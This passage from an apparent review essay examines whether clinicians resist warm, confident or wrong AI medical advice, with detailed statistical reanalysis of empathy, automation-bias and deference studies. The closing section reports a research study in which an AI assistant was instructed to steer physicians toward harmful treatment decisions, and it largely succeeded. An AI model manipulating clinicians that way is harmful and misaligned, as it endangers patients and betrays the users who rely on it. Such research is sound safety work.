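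Both exceptions were dermatology studies. In one, by Reynolds and colleagues, physician raters found dermatologists more empathetic than ChatGPT (p = .001), and non-physicians leaned the same way, but not significantly (p = .09). The non-physicians' preference may have been just as large but less precisely estimated, so these results don't show that physicians were less influenced by a friendly manner. The dermatologists were answering their own patients with the records at hand, which may have helped them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the only other study in the review with this feature favoured the chatbot. In the other dermatology study, researchers counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in the answers. The clinicians used more of them than Google's Med-PaLM 2, but the count doesn't measure how readers responded.

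Several studies in the review had both clinicians and patients rate the answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, reports that in one of these studies, by Armbruster and colleagues, 64 patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.18 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. Howcroft and colleagues note that the specialist raters also found GPT-4 significantly more empathetic. In a study of questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease, the comparison between rheumatologists' and patients' ratings differed between Chinese and English.

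The table shows how far each group rated the chatbot's empathy above the doctors'. A minus sign means the group rated the doctors higher. The scales differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Answers | Measure | Clinicians | Patients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer questions from Reddit | Points, scale 1–5 | +1.27 | +1.34 | Chen and colleagues |
| Explanations for cancer patients | Share rated great or excellent | +70 points | −5 points | Bai and colleagues |
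| Treatment decisions for cancer patients | Share rated great or excellent | +17 points | −53 points | Bai and colleagues |
| Lupus questions in Chinese | Points, scale 0–10 | +0.48 | +0.18 | Howcroft and colleagues |
| Lupus questions in English | Points, scale 0–10 | +0.13 | +1.32 | Howcroft and colleagues |

The clinicians' figures are clearly lower than the patients' only for the English lupus questions. If clinical training generally made people harder to impress with a warm manner, the clinicians' figures should be reliably lower.

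Ruben and colleagues had 1,454 lay participants rate answers to 65 of the 195 questions from the original Reddit study. The chatbot's answers scored 0.65 points higher for empathy, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Howcroft and colleagues calculated a difference of 1.91 standard deviations for the health professionals in the original study, more than twice as large. The procedure may explain much of this gap, because the professionals saw the two answers side by side, which exaggerates contrasts, while each lay participant read only one. Still, these results don't show that the professionals were stricter than lay people when rating the chatbot's empathy.

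### Can experts separate kindness from accuracy?

Two of the cancer studies offer some evidence that oncologists can find an answer kind without thinking better of its medicine.

In Chen and colleagues' 2024 study, oncologists scored Claude's answers 0.34 points above GPT-4's for empathy but scored the two almost equally for medical accuracy (3.55 and 3.57). GPT-4 scored only 0.11 above GPT-3.5 for empathy but 0.26 above it for accuracy, so the oncologists evidently weren't basing both scores on one overall impression. There could still be a smaller halo effect. If Claude's answers were slightly less accurate than GPT-4's, their warmth may have hidden the difference, and the researchers had no independent standard of accuracy to reveal it.

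The oncologists in Bai and colleagues' study rated the chatbot's explanations much higher for empathy than the doctors', but found more errors in them (180 in 2,364 answers, against 117 for the doctors). The paper reports p = .39 for the difference in accuracy, but an ordinary chi-squared test on its counts gives a p-value below .001. Warmth did not stop these experts from finding errors, but we can't tell whether they would have found more if the tone had been colder.

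In mental health, warmth and safety are harder to separate because comforting a person is part of the treatment. In *CounselBench* (2025), mental health professionals scored counselling answers and flagged unsafe ones. In an example of this kind of task from *CARE-MH* (2026), a model has to reply once, as a professional therapist, to an online post. The *CounselBench* professionals often rated language models' answers above those of online therapists, but also flagged many of them for problems such as giving medical advice that a counsellor shouldn't give. So they could think well of an answer and still see a danger in it. Without a lay group, we can't say that their training gave them this ability. We also don't know how many unsafe passages they missed because the surrounding text was kind.

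Research on how well experts agree about empathy gives more reason for doubt. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three experts, three language models and crowdworkers (people paid per task online) rated 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and the crowdworkers were less reliable than both groups. Expert agreement was high on visible features, such as whether a reply contained practical advice (0.77), and low on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings (0.29).

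Experts who agree more closely about empathy aren't necessarily better at discounting it. They may share a bias, and someone who recognises a warm reply more reliably may also respond to it more reliably. One of Kumar and colleagues' results looks like a halo effect. Under one of the four rating schemes, the experts scored each conversation for empathy, relevance and fluency, which ought to be fairly distinct. Each rating had a variance inflation factor above 10, which means that the other two accounted for more than 90% of its variation. If the three qualities really did vary together across the conversations, the experts should have agreed closely about which conversations were good, but their average kappa under this scheme was only 0.41. Each expert may have based all three ratings on one general impression. Kumar and colleagues instead suggest that the categories overlap, which could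 produce the same pattern. Their experts were specialists in communication, not clinicians, and the supportive replies came from people, so the finding is only suggestive for a doctor checking a chatbot.

The closest evidence on whether lay people notice accuracy comes from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar et al., 2024). Participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated even low-accuracy AI answers slightly above the doctors' on every measure, including validity and trustworthiness, though not significantly. They rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' on most measures. Lay people may therefore have noticed some of the difference in accuracy, but not enough to rate the low-accuracy answers below a doctor's.

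These participants look less protected than the oncologists who found 180 errors because they lacked the knowledge to detect a wrong answer. The study does not show that a friendly tone misled the participants. The inaccurate answers were also fluent and complete, so they might have seemed equally valid in a flat, clinical style.

### Why a correlation would not prove a halo effect

A researcher might try to measure the halo effect by testing whether empathy and accuracy ratings are less strongly correlated among doctors than among patients. None of the studies above reports this correlation for both kinds of rater on the same answers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues correlated the oncologists' ratings of quality and empathy, and Ruben and colleagues did the same for their lay participants. But the two groups read different answers, and the lay participants rated the overall quality of the information,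 not its accuracy.

Even if one did, it would be hard to interpret. Suppose that a rater's accuracy score depends on the answer's true accuracy *T* and its warmth *W*:

accuracy score = *aT* + *hW* + the rater's leniency + noise

Here *a* is how well the rater detects true accuracy, and *h* is the halo effect. If the empathy score is simply *W* plus the same leniency and some noise, and leniency is unrelated to the answers, then the two scores vary together by this amount:

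covariance = *a* × cov(*T*, *W*) + *h* × var(*W*) + var(leniency)

Only the middle term is the halo effect. The first term appears whenever warm answers are more accurate, as they may well be on a forum where a hurried doctor leaves out both sympathy and detail. The last term appears because some raters give high marks for everything.

The first term is larger for experts because they detect accuracy better. In an invented case, var(*W*) is 1, cov(*T*, *W*) is 0.5 and all raters are equally lenient. A lay group with *a* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.3 gets 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 from the first two terms. An expert group with *a* = 0.8 and no halo effect gets 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. In both groups, the scores vary together to the same degree, although warmth sways only the lay group.

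The error can also be in the opposite direction. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm-trained models were less accurate than the originals, so cov(*T*, *W*) could be negative in a mixture of answers from both. An expert who noticed the errors would then give warm answers lower accuracy scores, which could cancel a real halo effect and leave no correlation. The formula also holds only if warmth affects accuracy scores and not the reverse. A reader may find an answer caring because it is thorough and correct, so that its content raises the empathy score.

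Random assignment avoids most of these problems, and Ruben and colleagues used it to test a different cue, the stated author. They told some participants that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who wrote it. When participants believed that a physician had written the chatbot's answers, average scores rose from 3.30 to 3.65 for empathy, from 3.58 to 3.94 for trust and from 3.94 to 4.19 for quality of information. The text was the same, so the label must have caused the increase. This is not clearly a bias, because trusting a physician more than a chatbot may be sensible. No clinicians took part. The same design would measure whether expertise protects raters from warmth if it varied warm and neutral wording instead of the labels and included physicians among the raters.

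## Do experienced clinicians defer less to wrong AI advice?

Ratings are a poor guide to reliance, because a doctor can rate a chatbot's answer highly and still ignore it when she treats a patient. Most research on clinicians' reliance concerns automation bias, which can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to overlook something because the system did not mention it (an error of omission). A radiologist commits the first kind of error when she reports cancer because the software marked a harmless shadow.

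*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives an example of omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The test set contained far more AI errors than routine screening would.

Tone can more easily cause errors of commission (following wrong advice) than errors of omission (missing something the system didn't flag), because a missing prompt has no wording to carry a tone. The difference is smaller with chatbots, which can omit the right diagnosis from a warm reply that looks thorough.

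The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias in 2010. They concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Experts could still be much less affected than novices. To find out, researchers have to give the same wrong advice to people with different amounts of experience.

### Radiologists and an invented AI system

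In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how 27 radiologists responded to wrong AI suggestions when reading 50 mammograms. As Sánchez recounts, the radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

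| Radiologists | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The difference was 23 points smaller for the most experienced radiologists than for the least experienced, so experience gave them a lot of protection. But the most experienced still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Moderate experience gave hardly any protection, although the differences between the three groups are uncertain because they included only 27 people in total.

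These figures also don't show how many correct judgments the radiologists abandoned, because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones and not with unaided reading. An inexperienced reader can reach 80% under correct suggestions by copying them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inexperienced radiologists would have rated 45% of the 12 difficult images correctly without any suggestion, and very experienced ones 75%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy by about 25 points and the very experienced group's by about 30. Yet the very experienced group would have shown higher relative self-reliance, because it would have kept 61% of its correct ratings and the inexperienced group only 44%.

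Sánchez warns against taking the size of the effect as an estimate for routine screening, because wrong suggestions were much more common than in real use and no patient depended on the readings. The experiment still shows that experienced specialists can defer heavily on a central task in their own field. The advice was only a category on a scale, so such heavy deference doesn't require a warm or eloquent adviser. It may not require an AI adviser either, since in another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

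### When experience does not predict the benefit

A larger study gives less reason to rely on experience. In 2024, Feiyang Yu and colleagues analysed how AI assistance affected 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much the assistance helped or harmed a radiologist. The AI's errors had a large effect, making the radiologists less accurate.

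This seems to conflict with the mammography result, but the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues looked for predictors of the effect of assistance, which includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. A simple model shows how that can hide differences in deference. Suppose a reader is right in a share *b* of cases when working alone, and the AI is right in a share *q*. She copies the AI's answer in a share *c* of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and otherwise keeps her own. Suppose too that she would do equally well alone on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Then:

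- when the AI is right, her accuracy rises by *c*(1 − *b*)
- when the AI is wrong, her accuracy falls by *cb*
- over all cases, her accuracy changes by *c*(*q* − *b*)

If a reader and the AI are each right 75% of the time, copying the AI's answers doesn't change the reader's overall accuracy, however often she does it. But when the AI is wrong, a reader who copies 10% of its answers loses 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and one who copies 60% loses 45. A study of the overall effect would find no difference between these two readers. Experience could therefore protect radiologists against wrong advice without predicting how much they benefit from assistance on average.

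In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with an AI's diagnosis alone and then with the diagnosis and an explanation. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% when explanations were added, although seeing the images a second time may have contributed. The gain had almost no correlation with experience (−0.08, p = .55). As with the chest X-rays, this doesn't tell us whether the senior dermatologists were better at rejecting wrong explanations.

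The eye-tracking data suggest how dermatologists might come to reject the AI's advice. They fixed their gaze an average of 19.6 times when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, compared with 14.2 times when the two agreed. Disagreement may have made them look more closely, or the images they disagreed on may have been harder to interpret.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people, physicians and students

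Xu, Hu and colleagues tested both lay people and clinicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. After a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, the 623 lay participants decided whether each photograph of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with dozens of conditions to consider and no patient history. Another 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians.

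Each person judged 12 images. The AI was wrong on exactly two for each lay participant and on an average of 2.5 for each physician. Half of the groups diagnosed each image alone and then revised their answer with the AI's help, while the others saw the AI's answer first.

The researchers also divided participants by the kind of support they received. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its stated confidence. A second also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, and a third also saw similar images with the same diagnosis. For the fourth group, the language model GPT-4V explained the prediction in words.

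An image classifier made each diagnosis, and the researchers instructed GPT-4V to justify it whether it was right or wrong. They asked for short bullet points listing only criteria the model was certain of. The resulting explanations argued confidently for one answer, with no sympathy or friendly conversation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Because the explanations also gave reasons that the bare prediction lacked, the experiment can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the added content.

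### How the lay participants responded

The AI's help raised lay people's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but its effect depended on whether the AI was right.

| Support shown to lay people | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
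| Language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations in words produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, but the bare prediction already produced about 70% of that loss. Adding words increased the loss by 6.5 points, which was not statistically significant on its own (p = .108). The evidence for a special effect of language comes from a test that combines the larger gain with the larger loss (p = .035). Language most likely made lay people more deferential, but most of their deference didn't depend on it.

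In one case, the classifier wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is one of the warning signs that participants had just learned. A novice could see that the mole was uneven and take this as confirmation, without knowing, as a specialist would, that harmless moles can be uneven too.

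Lay people also responded to poor verbal explanations. Three dermatologists had scored all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI's diagnosis was right but its explanation scored badly, lay accuracy rose about 9 to 12 points more with verbal explanations than with heat maps or similar images. Readable prose evidently persuaded people even when specialists rated its content poorly. When the diagnosis was wrong, the poor verbal explanations did no significant extra harm to accuracy.

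### Could wrong advice have made the physicians worse?

Wrong AI advice did not detectably reduce physicians' accuracy with any kind of support (p-values from .328 to 1.000). Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient and call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall". In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians "caught AI errors".

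The physicians had little accuracy to lose, however, because working alone they put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. Even if they had copied every wrong answer, their accuracy could have fallen by only about 11.5 points, assuming they would otherwise have done about as well on the images the AI got wrong as on the rest. The lay participants, who started near 70%, lost 21.1 points with verbal explanations, which is more than the physicians could have lost.

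The model of blind copying shows how serious this problem is. Suppose lay people and physicians both copied the AI in 30% of cases, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy would change as follows, in percentage points.

| Group | Unaided accuracy | Calculated change, AI right | Calculated change, AI wrong | Calculated change, all images | Observed change, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
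| Lay people | 69.7% | +9.1 | −20.9 | +4.1 | +6.1 |
| Physicians | 11.5% | +26.6 | −3.5 | +20.3 | +21.5 |

Two equally gullible groups would thus produce roughly the observed pattern, with a large loss for lay people and a barely visible one for physicians. The model is crude, and the 30% is chosen to fit. It shows only that the physicians' results would look much the same whether or not they copied blindly.

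A loss of 3.5 points would also have been hard to detect. If the researchers divided the physicians evenly, about 77 of them made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and together they received wrong advice in about 190 cases. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with about 22 correct answers that the advice could overturn. Five or six of those answers would have come from physicians who read verbal explanations, so a 30% loss in that group would be one or two answers.

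As in the experiment on factual questions by Yazan and colleagues, accuracy also doesn't change when someone switches from one wrong answer to another. To measure resistance on such a hard task, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's specific error.

Some evidence suggests that the physicians were reluctant to take advice in general. With the AI's help, they put the correct diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%, so they must have declined to put many correct suggestions first. They listed the correct diagnosis somewhere among their three answers in about 60% of cases, so many probably added the AI's suggestion below their own. That is a sensible way to hedge, but it gives less weight to correct advice as well as wrong advice.

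Xu's explanation, as Zewe reports it, is that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This matches the theory that expertise protects people by letting them examine content. But on these images, the physician's own diagnosis was usually wrong, so a physician could reject the AI's error and still misdiagnose the patient.

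The physicians' confidence is more informative about the effect of words. Verbal explanations improved their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the bare prediction, though the difference could easily be chance. Their confidence rose significantly with verbal explanations (by 3.5 points) but not with the bare prediction (by 1.8 points). The difference between those two increases was not significant either, so this is only a hint that verbal explanations reassure experts more than a bare prediction does without making them more accurate. The added confidence was not obviously misplaced, since physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with verbal explanations than without AI, including when the AI was wrong.

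### Medical students on the same images

The students and physicians did the same task, so differences in difficulty should not affect the comparison between them. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they gave correct answers, but only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% CI 0.4 to 13.0, p = .037), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = .005).

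These differences are modest, much smaller than the contrast between a 21-point loss and none. They also don't cleanly measure deference, because a participant can get every image that the AI got wrong wrong too without following the AI. With two or three such images each and an 11.5% chance of getting any one right, about 74% of physicians would fail on all of them through their own errors alone. If students were slightly less accurate, at just over 8%, the figure would be about 81%. That difference in accuracy would be enough to produce the observed gap even if neither group paid attention to the AI.

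The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Anyone who knew enough to answer correctly on a case the AI got wrong could not count as deferential, so the definition sorts weaker participants into that group. The finding may still be true, which would be worrying because the people who most need help would be the easiest to mislead.

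The preprint's tables do not show resistance rising steadily with years of practice, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department of biomedical informatics, claims that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Across students and physicians together, the deferential share was 16 points lower for people with 10 to 20 years of experience than for those with one to three years. For those with more than 20 years it was only 3 points lower, which was not significant. Among physicians alone, no level of experience differed significantly from the comparison group, and the very imprecise estimate for those with over 20 years pointed towards more deference. The physicians averaged six years in practice, so the study had few very experienced physicians from whom to estimate a trend. Resistance also weakened for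 some physicians who saw the AI's verdict before forming their own.

Scores on a short reasoning test predicted deference about as well as medical training did. Participants answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if ten printers print ten pages in ten seconds. Each additional point on the test was associated with a deferential share 4.4 percentage points lower, so a two-point difference in score was associated with a slightly larger gap than the one between students and physicians. People who check their first impulse may also check the AI's answer. They may also just be better at diagnosis, which would lower their deferential share because of how deference was defined.

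Xu and colleagues provide good evidence that lay people follow wrong advice, and weaker evidence that fluent language makes this worse. Their evidence that physicians resist wrong advice is much less secure. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had far more accuracy to lose than these physicians, and even the most experienced radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. A fairer test would use images that physicians diagnose correctly about 70% of the time on their own, and give wrong advice on some of them.

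### Does training in AI protect physicians?

If medical knowledge protects doctors only partly, teaching them how AI systems fail might provide the rest. In Yazan and colleagues' study of chatbot answers, people who said they knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, which gives this idea some support. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had received such training.

NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, summarises their randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each physician worked through six fictitious patient cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors, in three of the six cases according to Sánchez. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

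The physicians who received flawed suggestions had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. Their average includes people who never opened ChatGPT, and half of the cases contained no errors. The effect of reading a flawed suggestion was therefore probably larger than the difference between the groups.

The comparison group received good advice, so the gap between the groups might reflect help from ChatGPT as well as harm from the errors. Another trial in Sánchez's review makes harm the more likely explanation. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). If good advice helps physicians so little, a clear gap between good and flawed advice probably comes mostly from the flaws. But the two trials used different cases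 and models, so this inference is rough.

Goh and colleagues also found that GPT-4 scored 92% when it worked alone. Physicians with access to the model scored far lower, so they can't have been copying all its answers. Clinicians can evidently ignore much correct advice and still be vulnerable to wrong advice, so general scepticism doesn't necessarily protect them.

Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong AI advice. As Sánchez points out, it doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost twice as much, or the same amount. The trial also provides no evidence about clinical experience or warmth. It changed the medical content of ChatGPT's suggestions and, like the studies of radiologists and skin diagnosis, did not compare a warm version with a neutral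 one.

To measure the course's benefit, researchers would have to give untrained physicians the same test. If they also compared warm and neutral wording, they could see whether the course helps physicians discount a friendly manner, but that would require many more than 44 participants.

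## Do clinicians resist wrong advice that is framed to persuade?

The experiments on mammograms and skin images varied whether the AI's advice was right. Other researchers have changed the wording of the advice, shown sources alongside it, or had a chatbot argue for a harmful choice. None of them isolated the effect of warmth. They mostly tested confidence cues and evidence that looks stronger than it is, which experts may find harder to discount than a compliment.

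### An instruction or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few studies to test how the wording of AI advice affects both clinicians and lay people. In 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

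The researchers randomly assigned the man's race and religion. Some participants decided without AI, while others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had deliberately biased one version of the model to recommend the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some saw the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

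Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. With the biased model's instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and non-experts' odds were 1.55 times as high. For Muslim men, the figures were 1.49 for clinicians and 1.72 for non-experts. When the same model only raised flags, neither group showed a significant disparity.

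Adam and colleagues also measured how strongly people followed the advice. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of calling the police when the AI advised it divided by the odds when it did not. With an odds ratio of 2.82, someone who calls the police in 20% of cases without that advice would call in 41% of cases with it. The last column divides the ratio for instructions by the ratio for flags.

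| Group | Model | Instruction | Flag | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.2 |
| Non-experts | Biased | 3.82 | 0.99 | 3.9 |
| Clinicians | Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Non-experts | Unbiased | 2.87 | 1.18 | 2.4 |

The last column gives the tone effect as a ratio, so dividing the non-experts' figure by the clinicians' measures how much expertise protected the clinicians. For the biased model the result is 1.2, where 1 would mean no protection. The published confidence intervals imply a range of about 0.5 to 2.6 around that result, so the clinicians could have had substantial protection or been more susceptible than the non-experts. The figure for the unbiased model, 1.4, is about as imprecise. Adam and colleagues are right that clinical expertise did not significantly reduce the effect, but they overstate the result when they write that biased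 models influenced clinicians as much as non-experts.

The clinicians' training may also have been of limited use, because deciding whether to send the police is not strictly a medical judgment. The researchers point out, though, that clinicians make similar decisions about restraints and hospital guards. The instructions and flags also differed in content as well as manner. With instructions, participants always saw a recommendation, for either the police or medical help. With flags, they saw nothing when the model favoured medical help, which may explain some of the flags' weaker influence.

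### Direct recommendations are not always more dangerous

Two other experiments make it look less promising for hospitals to protect staff by presenting AI output as information instead of instructions. The idea behind this approach is that flags may leave people freer to use their own judgment.

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, designed their display with Adam and colleagues' result in mind. They asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A simulated clinical trial always showed a survival benefit for the same treatment, while a simulated AI model's predictions for the individual patient sometimes favoured the other. The model predicted outcomes but did not recommend a treatment. When its predictions conflicted with the trial, most physicians still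 moved towards the treatment with the better predicted outcome, often before reading anything about the model's training or validation.

Moving was not always a mistake, since many of the patients would not have qualified for the trial. More worryingly, the physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading information about its quality, but most could not describe the validation procedures it covered. The disclosure seems to have worked partly as a confidence cue, reassuring the physicians simply because it was there.

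In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that the most direct format of AI advice, a single recommended treatment, gave the best results. In their preregistered experiment, 228 American critical care physicians treated difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician received either a single recommendation, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid. A panel of five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment in advance.

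The advice was often poor. Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Physicians without AI did so in 47.1%, which did not differ significantly from the rate for any of the three formats.

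Physicians given a single recommendation deferred to it somewhat. The share who chose exactly the treatment that the AI recommended rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. But many others adjusted a poor recommendation to a neighbouring treatment, with slightly more or less fluid or blood-pressure medication, and these neighbouring choices were optimal much more often than distant ones. One participant wrote that the AI prompted more thought because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The gentler wording also steered physicians away from good treatments. When the AI wrongly listed a good treatment among those to avoid, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

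The three formats differed in content as well as tone, so this doesn't show that a commanding manner is harmless. It does suggest why the crisis hotline result was different. Someone choosing between police and an ambulance can only accept or reject an instruction, while a physician with about 15 possible treatments can accept part of it. The sepsis physicians were also working in their own specialty, so they knew enough to see which part to change.

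### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

An AI system can also make its advice more convincing by citing evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and kept or changed their own.

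After physicians saw the system's answer, their average accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, relative self-reliance (the share who kept their right answer) averaged 64.6%, but it differed greatly across subsets of these cases.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the system's right answer after a wrong one | Kept a right answer against the system's wrong one |
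|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None seemed supportive | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The right-hand column is based on only 48 decisions. The confidence intervals are 17% to 53% where a citation seemed supportive and 79% to 100% where none did. These intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

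The cause is harder to establish, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. A physician who was unsure of her answer might have both read the passages more generously and given up her answer more easily. Some errors may have been subtler, so that the cited passage seemed to fit. In either case, a citation could predict deference without causing all of it.

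It was also reasonable for physicians to give the citations weight. The system was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated the passages found at least one supportive, and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians who found a citation supportive corrected 93 errors and gave up 15 right answers, so heeding citations helped them far more often than it hurt. An expert who distrusted all citations would reject good advice as well as bad.

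Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because the physicians had to read and judge every passage before giving their final answer. The researchers hid the names of the sources, so a textbook's reputation could not have swayed the physicians, and the system gave only its chosen option, without any reassuring prose. A better explanation is that even careful reasoning can be biased when the evidence is ambiguous, as in Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment. A passage about the right disease that does not quite settle the question is ambiguous, and physicians who knew the system's answer may have read such a passage as support for it.

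Chanda and colleagues did not include a lay group or a group that saw the same answers without citations. Accuracy improved at every level of experience, but as with the chest X-ray study, an average gain is little evidence of who resisted the wrong answers.

### Errors in empathetic drafts

Many clinicians see AI text as a draft to approve, often written in a considerate tone. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the replies.

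On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. Each of the four flawed drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. The drafts were ordinary messages in the physicians' own field, where their knowledge should have helped them.

Three quarters of the physicians agreed that the drafts were empathetic, but the experiment doesn't show that empathy made them less vigilant, because it had no neutral drafts for comparison. Reading 18 fluent drafts, most of them sound, could have the same effect on anyone. Of the 20 physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy but only 70% that they were accurate, so at least four trusted drafts that they would not call accurate. This is a slight hint that trust rested on more than accuracy. Those physicians may have been responding to how the drafts were written, or relying on their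 own ability to catch mistakes.

Clinicians use few such drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) put overall use at 19.4% among 75 health professionals in New York. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports low adoption in other real-world pilots, and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. But the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and a busy physician may skip one for that reason alone. Low use is therefore weak evidence of whether clinicians would catch errors in the drafts they do use.

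### An assistant with harmful instructions

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested an assistant that, unlike the drafting system, had instructions to mislead physicians. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with serious brain conditions. With the assistant's help, they made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases in this field.

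Each physician used the same AI model in two conditions without knowing that the conditions differed. The model had instructions to steer physicians towards correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful ones in the adversarial condition. Experts decided by consensus which options were correct and which were harmful.

| Outcome | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
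| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
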